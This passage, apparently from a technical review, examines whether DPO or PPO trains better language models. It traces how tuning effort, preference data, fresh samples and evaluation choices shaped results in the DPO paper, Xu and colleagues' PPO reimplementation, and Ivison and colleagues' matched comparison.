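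Still, this is the fairest of the three comparisons. PPO had more runs than DPO, better information about the reward, and an engineer who was trying to improve it. Implementation effort could still confound the result, but only if the extra tuning of PPO missed settings that would have closed a clear gap. The bigger limitation is that the experiment used a small model, short texts and unusually clean data.

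### Reddit summaries

For summarisation, DPO and PPO started from the same released GPT-J model, which CarperAI, the group behind trlX, had fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The preference pairs came from an earlier OpenAI project and compared summaries from a different model, so DPO lacked the advantage it had on film reviews. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with the human-written ones in the test set.

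DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. The team tried temperatures from 0 to 1 for both. PPO got much worse at higher temperatures, dropping to about the level of the untrained GPT-J, while DPO changed little.

The team also compared the two methods directly, with DPO at a temperature of 0.25 and PPO at 0. Human raters preferred DPO's summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time when its instructions asked for a concise summary and 47% when they didn't. The second figure puts PPO ahead, so the winner of a close comparison depended on one instruction to the judge. (The team used the first prompt for its main results because the second made GPT-4 favour long, repetitive summaries more than people did.)

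The same DPO and PPO policies also summarized news articles, which neither had trained on. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons, and PPO's did in 26%. DPO's lead therefore held on new text, but because the PPO policy was the same one, any weakness in its training would have affected this result too.

The authors' comments on tuning concern DPO. They wrote that they had not meaningfully tuned $\beta$, so the results might underestimate DPO. The appendix gives $\beta=0.5$ for this task and 0.1 elsewhere, with a learning rate of 0.000001 and a batch size of 64 throughout. They evidently gave some thought to $\beta$, but nothing suggests a large search.

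The paper describes no search over PPO's settings on this task, so DPO's light tuning doesn't show that PPO was tuned more. If the PPO result came from one run with a library's example settings, neither method was tuned much, and that would probably have hurt PPO more.

Later work on the same dataset makes this worry more serious. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes the first open reproduction of OpenAI's 2020 scaling results for TL;DR. It uses a new pipeline and lists more than 20 implementation details that mattered. Its 2.8B and 6.9B models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B model. So in May 2023, nobody outside OpenAI had publicly shown that their PPO code could match the original results on this task. Five months later, Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) was still working through OpenAI's 2019 code to match its learning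 curves.

Unequal implementation effort could therefore have affected the TL;DR comparison. Better PPO settings might easily have made up DPO's four-point lead, but the paper doesn't give enough information to tell how much they would have helped.

### Dialogue

The third task used Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 conversations, each ending in a preference pair. No standard SFT model existed for it, so the team trained Pythia on the preferred responses and then ran DPO on the resulting model. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with the preferred ones in the test set.

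For this task, the team used a 6-billion-parameter PPO model that another developer had trained on the same dataset with trlX and released, rather than training their own. They could find no prompt or temperature at which it beat the plain 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. RLHF training should not leave a model worse than a smaller one without it. The most likely explanations are a bad training run or a mismatch in prompt format, and either would be a fault in that release.

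"Direct Preference Optimization" did not count this result as a win over PPO. It replaced the released model with best-of-128 sampling, which it called a rough proxy for PPO. In this method, the SFT model writes 128 responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. DPO did about as well as this proxy or better, with a small fraction of the compute per answer.

How good is the proxy? Best-of-$N$ sampling has no training loop that can go wrong, so in that respect it may flatter PPO. It also has a ceiling. Its divergence from the SFT model is at most

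$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 3.86 for $N=128$. A PPO policy can go further, and the team's own sweep on film reviews included KL targets up to 12 (divergences on different tasks are only loosely comparable). Whether going further would have helped depends on how reliable the reward model was. The proxy could therefore be too strong or too weak.

Of the three comparisons, this one provides the least evidence about PPO. Its only PPO policy had an unknown tuning history and didn't work, which leaves only a comparison between DPO and a sampling procedure. Xu and colleagues later trained a stronger PPO model on the same dataset.

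### What the authors claimed

Rafailov and colleagues were fairly careful in the body of the paper. They claimed that DPO strictly dominated PPO in the sentiment experiment, and their curves support this. They did not claim to have found PPO's best possible score on the other two tasks, and they left much larger models to future work, since theirs had at most about 6 billion parameters.

The abstract goes further than the experiments. It claims that DPO exceeds PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment and "matches or improves response quality in summarization and single-turn dialogue". A reader would naturally assume that DPO was compared with PPO in dialogue too, and would learn about the failed checkpoint and the stand-in only from the experiments section.

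Lambert's December 2023 Interconnects post *Do we need RL for RLHF?* reported that Rafailov, a co-author of the DPO paper, had publicly listed experiments that researchers still needed to run in the open before anyone could conclude that one algorithm was better.

### How the belief spread

The first prominent model trained with DPO was *Zephyr* (2023), a chat model with 7 billion parameters that came out in October, about four months after the DPO paper. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates responses from 1 to 10, it beat Llama2-Chat-70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained partly with PPO. The Allen Institute for AI then used DPO to train a model with 70 billion parameters, Tülu 2.

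The two models differed in base model, fine-tuning data and preference data as well as algorithm, so Zephyr's result can't show whether DPO is better than PPO. GPT-4 both labelled Zephyr's preference data and judged the models, and Zephyr's developers warned that GPT-4 is biased towards models distilled from it and towards wordy answers.

Zephyr's developers also did some tuning, trying several combinations of SFT and DPO training length that scored between 6.98 and 7.26 on MT-Bench. In Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, from November 2023, Lambert noted that many people would attribute differences of that size to noise. He thought a lower learning rate explained much of DPO's sudden success. Zephyr and Tülu 2 both used 0.0000005, half the rate in the DPO paper and 600 times lower than a common default. The Tülu 2 team, which included Lambert, copied Zephyr's settings, and its first 70-billion-parameter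 run worked. DPO had therefore needed a search for good settings, but other teams could reuse the settings one team had found.

Writing in Interconnects, Lambert thought it was "up to chance" that the breakthrough models had used DPO, and credited the data and the exploration of hyperparameters instead. But DPO's simplicity also helps explain why DPO models filled the leaderboards. DPO took only a few extra lines in existing training code, and Lambert (2024), in *Life after DPO*, predicted that its simplicity would lead to more DPO models than any other kind. A leaderboard shows the best of the submitted models, so the algorithm with more entries is more likely to come first even if it is no better. The extra attempts across the community have the same effect as a larger tuning budget.

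Praise for DPO's simplicity then turned into claims about its performance. In January 2024 Andrew Ng, a well-known machine-learning teacher, wrote in his newsletter (*AI Discovers New Antibiotics, OpenAI Revamps Safety, Researchers Define AGI*) that the DPO paper made him want to give its authors a standing ovation, and he singled out how much simpler the method was than RLHF. Two weeks later Kshitij Aggarwal, introducing the paper to a journal club, cited Ng's praise and described DPO as "emerging as a superior method". In *A Comparative Analysis of Direct Preference Optimization and Proximal Policy Optimization*, Arike, Mendez and colleagues reported that initial results suggested DPO was more "performant than PPO".

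Other papers describe DPO more modestly. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) calls it a highly successful and straightforward alternative to RLHF, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues for it on the grounds of simpler implementation and more stable training. Neither description implies that DPO produces the better model.

### Contrary evidence at the time

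Some teams were already getting different results in late 2023. The developers of Starling, another chat model with 7 billion parameters, found that online methods such as PPO gave comparably strong results with the right hyperparameters, which were hard to find. A preliminary DPO run did not significantly improve on their starting model. They suspected that the starting model had already had similar offline training, which would make the run a poor test of DPO.

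PPO slightly outperformed DPO in Nvidia's experiments with its HelpSteer dataset. But as Lambert pointed out in Interconnects, Nvidia's DPO learning rate was 0.000009, 18 times the rate that had worked for Zephyr. In this comparison, DPO may well have been the under-tuned method.

Commercial practice also did not fit well with the belief that DPO was better. Xu and colleagues observed that the most successful applications, ChatGPT and Claude, were built with PPO, while many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from DPO. In November 2023 Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he had not heard of any industrial API model trained with DPO, and that at least one company had tried and rejected it.

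The large laboratories' success with PPO is weaker evidence for the method than it may appear. ChatGPT launched six months before the DPO paper, so OpenAI cannot have chosen PPO over DPO when building it. The laboratories also had working PPO code, engineers who knew it well and expensive preference data, and they published no comparison with DPO. Their success shows that PPO could work very well with a great deal of effort, which the academic comparisons had not tested. The division didn't last long either, since Meta used both PPO and DPO for Llama 3, released in April 2024.

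## Xu and colleagues' 2024 reimplementation of PPO

In April 2024, Xu and colleagues tested how well PPO could do if somebody outside a large laboratory worked hard on it, a question the academic comparisons of 2023 had left open. They started with the PPO code in DeepSpeed-Chat, Microsoft's open-source RLHF library, and made three additions. They reported that their version beat DPO on every task they tested, from dialogue to competitive programming.

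On one programming benchmark, PPO was well behind a version of DPO before the additions and well ahead of it afterwards, which directly shows that implementation effort can reverse a ranking. But the team also put more work into PPO than into DPO on some tasks, so its conclusions need the same scrutiny as the 2023 results.

### The three additions

The first addition was advantage normalisation. After PPO has computed an advantage for every token in a batch, the code subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

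$$\tilde A_t=\frac{\hat A_t-\mathrm{mean}(\hat A)}{\mathrm{std}(\hat A)}$$

Suppose a team replaces a reward model that gives scores from 0 to 1 with one that gives scores from 0 to 10. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the advantages become ten times larger, and so does the policy's gradient. Other settings, such as the limit on gradient size, may then no longer fit. Normalisation removes this dependence on the scale of the reward. (GRPO does something similar, but separately for each prompt.)

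The second was a larger batch, up from 64 responses to 512. This matters most when success is rare. If 2% of the programs a policy writes pass their tests, a batch of 64 contains 1.3 working programs on average and none 27% of the time. A batch of 512 contains about 10, and the chance of having none is 0.003%. The larger batch also reduces the noise in the average gradient by a factor of $\sqrt 8$, or about 2.8, but each update requires eight times as much sampling.

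The third was a reference model that slowly follows the policy. In standard PPO the reference model is frozen, so the KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the SFT model. Xu and colleagues instead updated the reference model's weights with an exponential moving average:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\eta\,\theta$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets how fast the reference model follows. The effect is easiest to see in an extreme version, where training reaches the exact solution of the RLHF objective, replaces the reference model with that solution and starts again. The second solution is

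$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{2r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is what a frozen reference model would have given with half the KL coefficient. With two equally likely responses, rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta=1$, the better response goes from 73% after one round to 88% after two. A moving reference model therefore loosens the KL penalty over the course of training. It is arguably a small change to the algorithm, while the batch size is plainly a matter of tuning.

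### What the ablation shows

An ablation measures how much each part of a system contributes by adding or removing parts one at a time. Xu and colleagues added the parts in the order above and tested PPO on three datasets. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues had used. APPS and CodeContests are collections of programming problems, where the reward comes from running the generated program on test cases.

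The most striking results are for Code Llama 34B on APPS. The scores below are pass@5, the share of problems where at least one of five attempts passes all the tests. The table also includes iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples new programs from the current policy, labels them and trains on the new pairs.

| APPS problems | Baseline PPO | Iterative DPO | PPO with all three additions | Baseline PPO minus DPO | Full PPO minus DPO |
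|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 18.0% | 34.2% | 44.4% | −16.2 | +10.2 |
| Interview | 2.4% | 9.3% | 18.0% | −6.9 | +8.7 |
| Competition | 1.1% | 3.7% | 9.1% | −2.6 | +5.4 |

A team that had stopped at the baseline PPO would have reported that iterative DPO beats PPO at all three levels of difficulty, by 16 points on introductory problems. The additions raised PPO's score on introductory problems by 26.4 points, more than two and a half times its final lead over iterative DPO. On competition problems, they multiplied PPO's score by eight.

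The baseline was working code from a well-known library, and its users could not have known from a score of 18.0% that 44.4% was achievable. Many comparisons from this period also took their PPO implementation from a library.

The contribution of each addition is harder to determine because the ablation added them in a fixed order, and the gain from each depends on what is already there. Xu and colleagues reported that increasing the batch size from 64 to 512 raised the APPS pass rate by about 10%, but a large batch might help less without normalised advantages. Testing this would take runs with every combination of additions.

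The results were quite different for dialogue. On HH-RLHF, the team scored responses with a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chat project. Baseline PPO, which had none of the additions, scored 0.706, already 0.095 above DPO's 0.611. Every version of PPO in the ablation scored between 0.70 and 0.72, so the three additions together gained at most 0.014.

This difference between the tasks makes sense because DeepSpeed-Chat was built for training chat models, so its defaults probably suited dialogue better than code. For dialogue, a reward model also gives every response a graded score, so a batch of 64 always contains something to learn from, whereas most attempts at a hard programming problem fail.

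The HH-RLHF result also supports the suspicion that the released PPO model Rafailov and colleagues borrowed for this dataset was faulty, since an ordinary library implementation of PPO did well on the same dataset a year later.

### How strong the dialogue results are

If the additions explain little of PPO's lead in dialogue, PPO may be the better algorithm there, DPO may have been badly tuned, or the measure may favour PPO. The last is plausible because PPO trains a policy to score highly on a reward model, and the test also used a reward model's score. Reward models trained on human preferences often share biases, such as scoring long answers higher, and a policy that learns to exploit a shared bias in one will also do well on the other.

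Xu and colleagues therefore also collected judgements from GPT-4 and from people. GPT-4 compared each method's responses to 100 queries with the dataset's preferred responses and with the SFT model's. With 100 comparisons and no ties, a true win rate of 50% will produce an observed win rate between about 40% and 60% in 95% of samples. A sample of this size is enough to confirm a large lead but not to distinguish a small one from no lead. Later comparisons that gave both algorithms the same data found a smaller gap.

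SafeRLHF, another dialogue dataset, labels responses separately for helpfulness and safety. Here Xu and colleagues put serious effort into DPO as well. They first fine-tuned the starting model on the dataset's safe responses, which made DPO safer. They also ran four rounds of iterative DPO, with a trained reward model labelling the new responses. Finally, they tried removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and then pairs in which both were safe. This improved safety but discarded some good responses, which hurt helpfulness.

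PPO outperforms DPO in the main SafeRLHF results. For Llama 2, however, the DPO model in that comparison was trained on the doubly filtered data. When Xu and colleagues trained PPO on the same filtered data, DPO did better, so the ranking depended on which pairs each method was trained on.

The filtering of DPO's data raised one of the scores in the table at the expense of another. Giving each method the data that suits it, much as each should get its own learning rate, would be reasonable if DPO's data had been chosen to maximise the scores the table reports, but it was not. Readers who take the table as a comparison on equal data will also be misled. SafeRLHF therefore gives at most weak support to a general claim that PPO is better.

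### The theorem and its example

Xu and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect trouble from DPO. Let $\Pi_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ be the set of policies one can get by fitting a reward model to the preference data and then solving the RLHF objective exactly. Let $\Pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ be the set of policies that minimise the DPO loss on the same data. Their theorem is that

$$\Pi_{\mathrm{PPO}}\subsetneq\Pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

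In words, every solution PPO can reach is also a solution for DPO, but DPO has some solutions that PPO does not.

The first half follows from the algebra behind DPO. The exact solution $\pi^*$ for a reward model $r$ has a DPO loss equal to the training loss of $r$, so if $r$ has the lowest possible loss, $\pi^*$ does too.

One example is enough for the second half. It has one prompt with three possible answers, and a dataset with one preference pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$.

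| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Since the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ the same probability, the DPO loss simplifies to

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right)=\log\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi(y_1)}\Big)^{\beta}\right)$$

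This falls to zero as $\pi(y_2)$ goes to zero, however much probability goes to $y_3$, as long as $y_1$ keeps some. DPO's loss is therefore the same for a policy that always gives the preferred answer as for one that gives $y_3$, an answer nobody has rated, 90% of the time and $y_1$ the rest.

PPO avoids $y_3$ even if its reward model is badly wrong about it. In Xu and colleagues' slides the reward model gives the three answers 1, 0 and 10. The KL penalty contains $\log(\pi(y_3)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_3))$, which is infinite if the policy gives $y_3$ any probability at all, so no finite reward can make up for it. (PPO's row is strictly a limit, since the exact solution leaves $y_2$ a tiny probability.)

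The example depends on the reference policy giving $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero, but a real language model's output layer gives every token some probability. Without the zero, the two sets are the same. For any policy $\pi$ that minimises the DPO loss, the reward $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ fits the preference data perfectly well, and the exact solution for that reward is $\pi$.

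A tiny reference probability doesn't restore the protection either. With the rewards in the slides and $\beta=0.1$, the exact solution of PPO's own objective prefers $y_3$ to $y_1$ as soon as the reference probability of $y_3$ is above $4\times10^{-40}$. For comparison, a 300-token response whose tokens have a typical probability of 74% is slightly more likely than that. PPO is protected in practice because it learns only from responses it has sampled, and it will never sample $y_3$ at such a low probability. The theorem is about exact solutions and doesn't account for sampling.

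The theorem also doesn't show that DPO training will reach the bad solution. Suppose the policy were a table with one adjustable number per answer, and probabilities proportional to the exponentials of those numbers. A gradient step on the DPO loss would raise the number for $y_1$, lower the one for $y_2$ and leave the one for $y_3$ unchanged, so the probability of $y_3$ would fall. For $y_3$ to become more likely, the answers have to share weights, as they do in a neural network.

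The failure does happen with shared weights. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) trained DPO on a small artificial problem 100 times with different seeds, and part of the probability moved to sequences outside the training data. Both the preferred and the rejected responses can lose probability during DPO training, and since probabilities sum to one, other responses must then gain it.

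Later theory supports the general concern but doesn't give a universal ranking. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO has no performance guarantee when the preference data cover only some of the possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO can learn the wrong preference, depending on how often each pair appears, even with unlimited data and exact optimisation. However, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case where RLHF and ordinary DPO reach equally good policies and an online version of DPO beats both. These results explain why DPO could fail, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

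### How much work each method received

For DPO, Xu and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, set $\beta$ to 0.1 and searched over batch sizes. They trained PPO for a long time, chose the checkpoint by validation score and used the three additions they had found by experimenting with PPO.

The fixed learning rate is probably the most serious problem. Experience with Zephyr and HelpSteer had already given good reason to think that DPO is sensitive to the learning rate, and a comparison that uses only one rate may easily miss the one that works.

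The choice of $\beta$ may also have hurt DPO's results. The team tested values from 0.05 to 0.2 in a separate sweep, but *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that 0.01 and 0.02 worked best when the SFT model served as the reference. Those experiments used other models and data, so they don't prove that a smaller $\beta$ would have helped here, but the team's sweep was too narrow to rule it out.

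The moving reference model is an especially clear case, because DPO has a reference model too. Gorbatovski and colleagues updated it during DPO training, either by taking a weighted average with the policy or by copying the policy at intervals. On Reddit summaries, with a model of 6.9 billion parameters, this improved DPO's win rate by 8.4%. With Llama 3, it raised scores on general chat benchmarks by up to 9.5 points. Xu and colleagues tested the idea as an improvement to PPO, but it could also have been applied to DPO.

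Some of the remaining difference is in the information each algorithm receives. On the programming tasks, PPO wrote new programs throughout training and learned from their test results, while plain DPO never gets results for its own programs. By the standard set out earlier, that is a property of the algorithm and not a lack of effort, but it does change what the comparison measures. *Humanline* (2025) cites earlier work in which PPO performed about as well as DPO when both were trained on fixed datasets, which suggests that the fresh samples may matter more than the loss function.

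A direct test on mathematics problems supports the same conclusion. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and with GRPO, and varied how often the current policy generated new responses for DPO training.

| Training method | Accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% |
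| DPO on responses from the starting model only | 53.7% |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 100 steps | 58.9% |
| DPO, sampling model updated every step | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 58.1% |

Fresh responses raised DPO's score by about 5 points, bringing it level with GRPO. The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so the differences among the last three rows are too small to distinguish from noise. The experiment used GRPO rather than PPO and tested mathematics rather than programming, but it separates the effect of the data source from that of the loss, which a comparison of plain DPO with PPO cannot do.

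For this reason the APPS comparison with iterative DPO is fairer than one with plain DPO, since both methods learned from new programs. PPO still led by 10.2 points on introductory problems. But iterative DPO didn't get a comparable round of improvements, so the lead may be due to PPO's extra tuning, the algorithm, or both.

The claim about PPO itself survives this criticism. The 44.4% result shows that PPO can perform that well, however little work went into its rival, and anyone who had dismissed PPO because of the 18.0% result would have been wrong.

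### The 0.0% score on CodeContests

The gap between PPO and DPO is widest on CodeContests, a set of competition problems that DeepMind assembled for its AlphaCode system. The score is 10@1k, meaning the model writes 1,000 programs for each problem, submits ten and gets credit if any of those is correct. Xu and colleagues' PPO model, with 34 billion parameters, scored 22.4% (37 of the 165 test problems), while DPO scored 0.0%. AlphaCode, with 41 billion parameters, scored 16.4% (27 problems).

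This doesn't prove that DPO can't learn to program, although the team wrote in its slides that DPO usually fails at hard tasks such as code generation.

But DPO training started from the fine-tuned Code Llama, which could already solve some of these problems, so a final score of zero means that training destroyed an ability the model had. Saving checkpoints during training and picking the best by validation score, as the team did for PPO, would have produced a model close to the starting one at worst.

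Xu and colleagues also ran DPO without prior fine-tuning, and it again ended near zero. This is part of the case for a real limit, since it shows that the collapse was not due to a single unlucky seed. The theorem's example also suggests how the collapse could happen. DPO can make the rejected programs less likely while probability shifts to text that is neither the accepted program nor the rejected one. This is especially damaging for code, because one wrong token can break a program.

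Other teams have trained code models with DPO without this collapse. In *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) had each model write eight answers per problem, ran the tests on them, and paired one passing answer with one failing answer. Training on about 3,000 pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama's score from 39.0% to 42.7% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Two other models also improved.

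The same study also tested pairs written by a different model. DeepSeek-Coder fell from 74.3% to 73.5% on a second benchmark, MBPP, after training on CodeQwen's pairs, but rose to 76.5% after training on its own. Mismatched data therefore did some harm, but came nowhere near reducing the score to zero. This is relevant to CodeContests, which includes correct and incorrect programs written by people. Plain DPO can use these as ready-made pairs, but they may look very unlike the model's own code.

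HumanEval and MBPP are much easier than CodeContests, so results on them may not show how well DPO works on hard problems. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) used harder problems and trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with DPO on its own programs, labelled by automatically generated tests. Its single-attempt score on APPS rose from 15.4% after SFT to between 16.3% and 18.0%, and its score on LiveCodeBench, another set of competition problems, rose from 21.1% to 24.6%. By August 2026, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) described preference optimisation as a standard technique for code models.

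A DPO run can also fail because of ordinary training settings. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training suddenly diverge, and they reduced the problem by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that most engineers never change. In their mathematics runs, online DPO with a frozen reference model also tended to collapse into very short responses, with a lower validation reward. Xu and colleagues' search over batch sizes would not have covered either setting.

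The 0.0% is therefore much better evidence of a failed training recipe than of a limit on what DPO can do. The successful DPO runs don't show that DPO equals PPO on CodeContests, since they used smaller models and mostly easier problems, and their gains were a few points. A fair test would train DPO on pairs of the model's own programs, try several learning rates, and select checkpoints the same way as for PPO. DPO might still fall well short of 22.4%, but a score of zero would be very surprising.

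## DPO and PPO compared on the same models and data

In both the 2023 experiments and Xu and colleagues' reply to them, one algorithm probably got more care than the other on at least some tasks. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided their effort more evenly in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started both algorithms from the same supervised model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, and gave both the same preference pairs. PPO had the higher average score on all five datasets, but its mean lead was only 0.7 points, far below its lead on Xu and colleagues' programming problems.

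The five datasets come from different sources. StackExchange contains pairs built from votes on a question-and-answer site, Chatbot Arena contains the choices of volunteers who chat with two models, and HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dialogue data. In the synthetic datasets, Nectar and UltraFeedback, language models wrote and rated the responses. The team cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, while Chatbot Arena had 20,465. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs and generated responses to the same prompts.

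They tested every model on 11 benchmarks in six categories and averaged the category scores. The supervised model scored 56.8 before any preference training.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

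Ivison and colleagues report that PPO's advantage is statistically significant at the 5% level, and a paired t-test on the five differences above gives a p-value of about 0.04. This test assesses whether the lead would hold on other datasets like these five, and it doesn't directly measure how much a score changes when somebody repeats the training. A discrepancy in one of the appendices may indicate the size of that change. PPO on UltraFeedback is listed there at 61.7 instead of 62.2, with what the team describes as the same setup, and the half-point difference is nearly as large as the mean lead.

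### What the 0.7 points consist of

The mean hides large differences between categories. Each number below is PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Category | StackExchange | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Reasoning | 0.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | +5.4 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Coding | +4.0 | +0.5 | +1.7 | +6.6 | +1.8 | +2.9 |
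| Truthfulness | −2.0 | −2.7 | −2.0 | −8.0 | +2.2 | −2.5 |
| Safety | +0.6 | +12.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 | +2.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.7 | −1.1 | +0.4 | −1.0 | +1.6 | +0.1 |

PPO is ahead in 15 of the 30 comparisons, behind in 14 and level in one, with a mean lead of 0.67 points. Its safety advantage comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where it leads by 12.1 points. On the other four datasets, it is 0.2 points behind on safety on average. The Chatbot Arena safety result contributes $12.1/30=0.40$ points to the overall mean, and without it the mean of the remaining 29 comparisons is 0.28. Truthfulness on Nectar is an outlier in DPO's favour, and leaving out both outliers gives a mean of 0.57. PPO's average lead is therefore not due to one outlier alone, although its size depends a lot on these two comparisons.

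PPO's advantage on the Chatbot Arena data is also hard to interpret. DPO training on these data lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, and PPO lowered it to 79.4. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers tend to prefer more toxic responses. If so, PPO did better because it learned the volunteers' preferences less well. A method that was worse at fitting preferences could show the same pattern, and PPO's lower scores for truthfulness and instruction following on this dataset are consistent with that.

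Coding is the only category in which PPO leads on every dataset. The supervised model scored 45.1 on coding, while the five DPO models averaged 43.5 and the five PPO models 46.4. More than half of PPO's 2.9-point lead therefore comes from coding ability lost during DPO training. A DPO setting that kept the policy closer to its starting point might have preserved more of that ability, but it might also have reduced DPO's gains in truthfulness.

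### The effect of the preference data

The choice of dataset mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. With DPO, scores for two datasets picked at random from the five differed by 2.9 points on average, about four times PPO's mean lead. Switching from the worst of the five to the best added 6.3 points with either algorithm. Across a wider set of 14 datasets, DPO's average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

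Changing how the preference labels were computed raised DPO's score by 0.7 points, which equals PPO's mean lead over DPO. UltraFeedback includes an overall score for each response and separate scores for aspects such as helpfulness. DPO reached 60.3 when the team used the overall scores to decide which response in a pair was better, and 61.0 when they used the average of the separate scores.

A comparison is therefore very weak evidence about the algorithms if each one uses different preference data, because an ordinary difference in data quality could easily outweigh a lead of this size.

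### Tuning and cost

The team tuned both algorithms in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback.

| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficients tried | 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325, 0.05 |
| Learning rates tried | 0.000005, 0.0000005, 0.00000005 | None listed besides 0.000001 |
| Other settings varied | None listed | Batch size, responses per prompt, steps per batch, up to three passes over the prompts |
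| Final KL coefficient | 0.01 | 0.05 (0.0325 with a larger reward model) |
| Final passes over the data | 3 | 1 |

These searches look roughly comparable. DPO's best settings were the ones the Zephyr developers had already found, so DPO also benefited from earlier work. The team searched over more kinds of settings for PPO and did more engineering on it, such as starting the critic from the reward model and giving a large negative reward to any response that reached the length limit.

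PPO leads by an average of 0.65 points on the two datasets used for the pilots and by 0.70 on the other three. If tuning had favoured PPO, its lead might be larger on the pilot datasets. With so few datasets this is a weak check, but it gives no sign that PPO won because it was better tuned.

PPO could have lost nearly all of its lead over DPO through one engineering choice. Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time, so the team tried sampling for 512 prompts at once instead of 64, while still using 64 responses per gradient step. At first this made training very unstable, because the stored probabilities and the critic's predictions were out of date by the time the later steps used them. Recomputing both before each step fixed the instability, and training time fell from 60 hours to 12. But the average score on UltraFeedback fell from 61.7 to 61.1, and DPO had scored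 61.0 on the same data. A team with less computing time could reasonably have kept the faster version and reported a tie.

PPO used far more compute than DPO. A PPO run took between 60 hours and three days, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model, while a DPO run took 9 hours. PPO therefore took eight or nine times as long, and the ratio in compute could be higher still, because the team used hardware pods of two sizes and gives the size only for PPO. A practitioner could try eight DPO configurations in the same time. If their scores had a standard deviation of half a point, the best of the eight would score about 0.7 points above the average, though part of that difference would be luck.

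Ivison and colleagues also ran both algorithms on an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3, without retuning either. PPO scored 64.9 and DPO 64.1, a gap close to the earlier mean. The paper's text describes DPO as the better method here, but the table shows the opposite. PPO was less predictable, however. When the team changed its training prompts to include more mathematics and code and used a larger reward model, PPO's average fell to 58.9, below the supervised model's 61.3. The same mixture of prompts had lowered the older model's average by only 0.4 points.

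### What PPO gets besides effort

If the two arms got roughly equal tuning, PPO's remaining lead may come from the fresh responses and reward-model scores that ordinary DPO lacks. PPO can also use a reward model larger than the policy. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs, PPO's average rose from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 53% to 58%. That put PPO 1.8 points ahead of DPO, but PPO had more information to draw on, because a larger reward model brings knowledge from its own earlier training. Unlabelled prompts could help too. With the large reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, accuracy on the test set reached 62%.

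A comparison that isolates the effect of fresh samples has to keep everything else the same, including the loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), using IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the implicit-reward difference between two responses towards a fixed target. The offline arm trained on stored pairs. In the online arm, the current policy generated two new responses to each prompt and a preference model selected the better one. The preference model was trained on the same stored pairs, so neither arm had extra labels.

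The policies had 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges, both to label the stored pairs and to evaluate the finished policies. The team compared the arms at equal KL divergence from the supervised model on four tasks, including Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue. Online training generally had a higher win rate at a given divergence, and its best score was higher on all four tasks.

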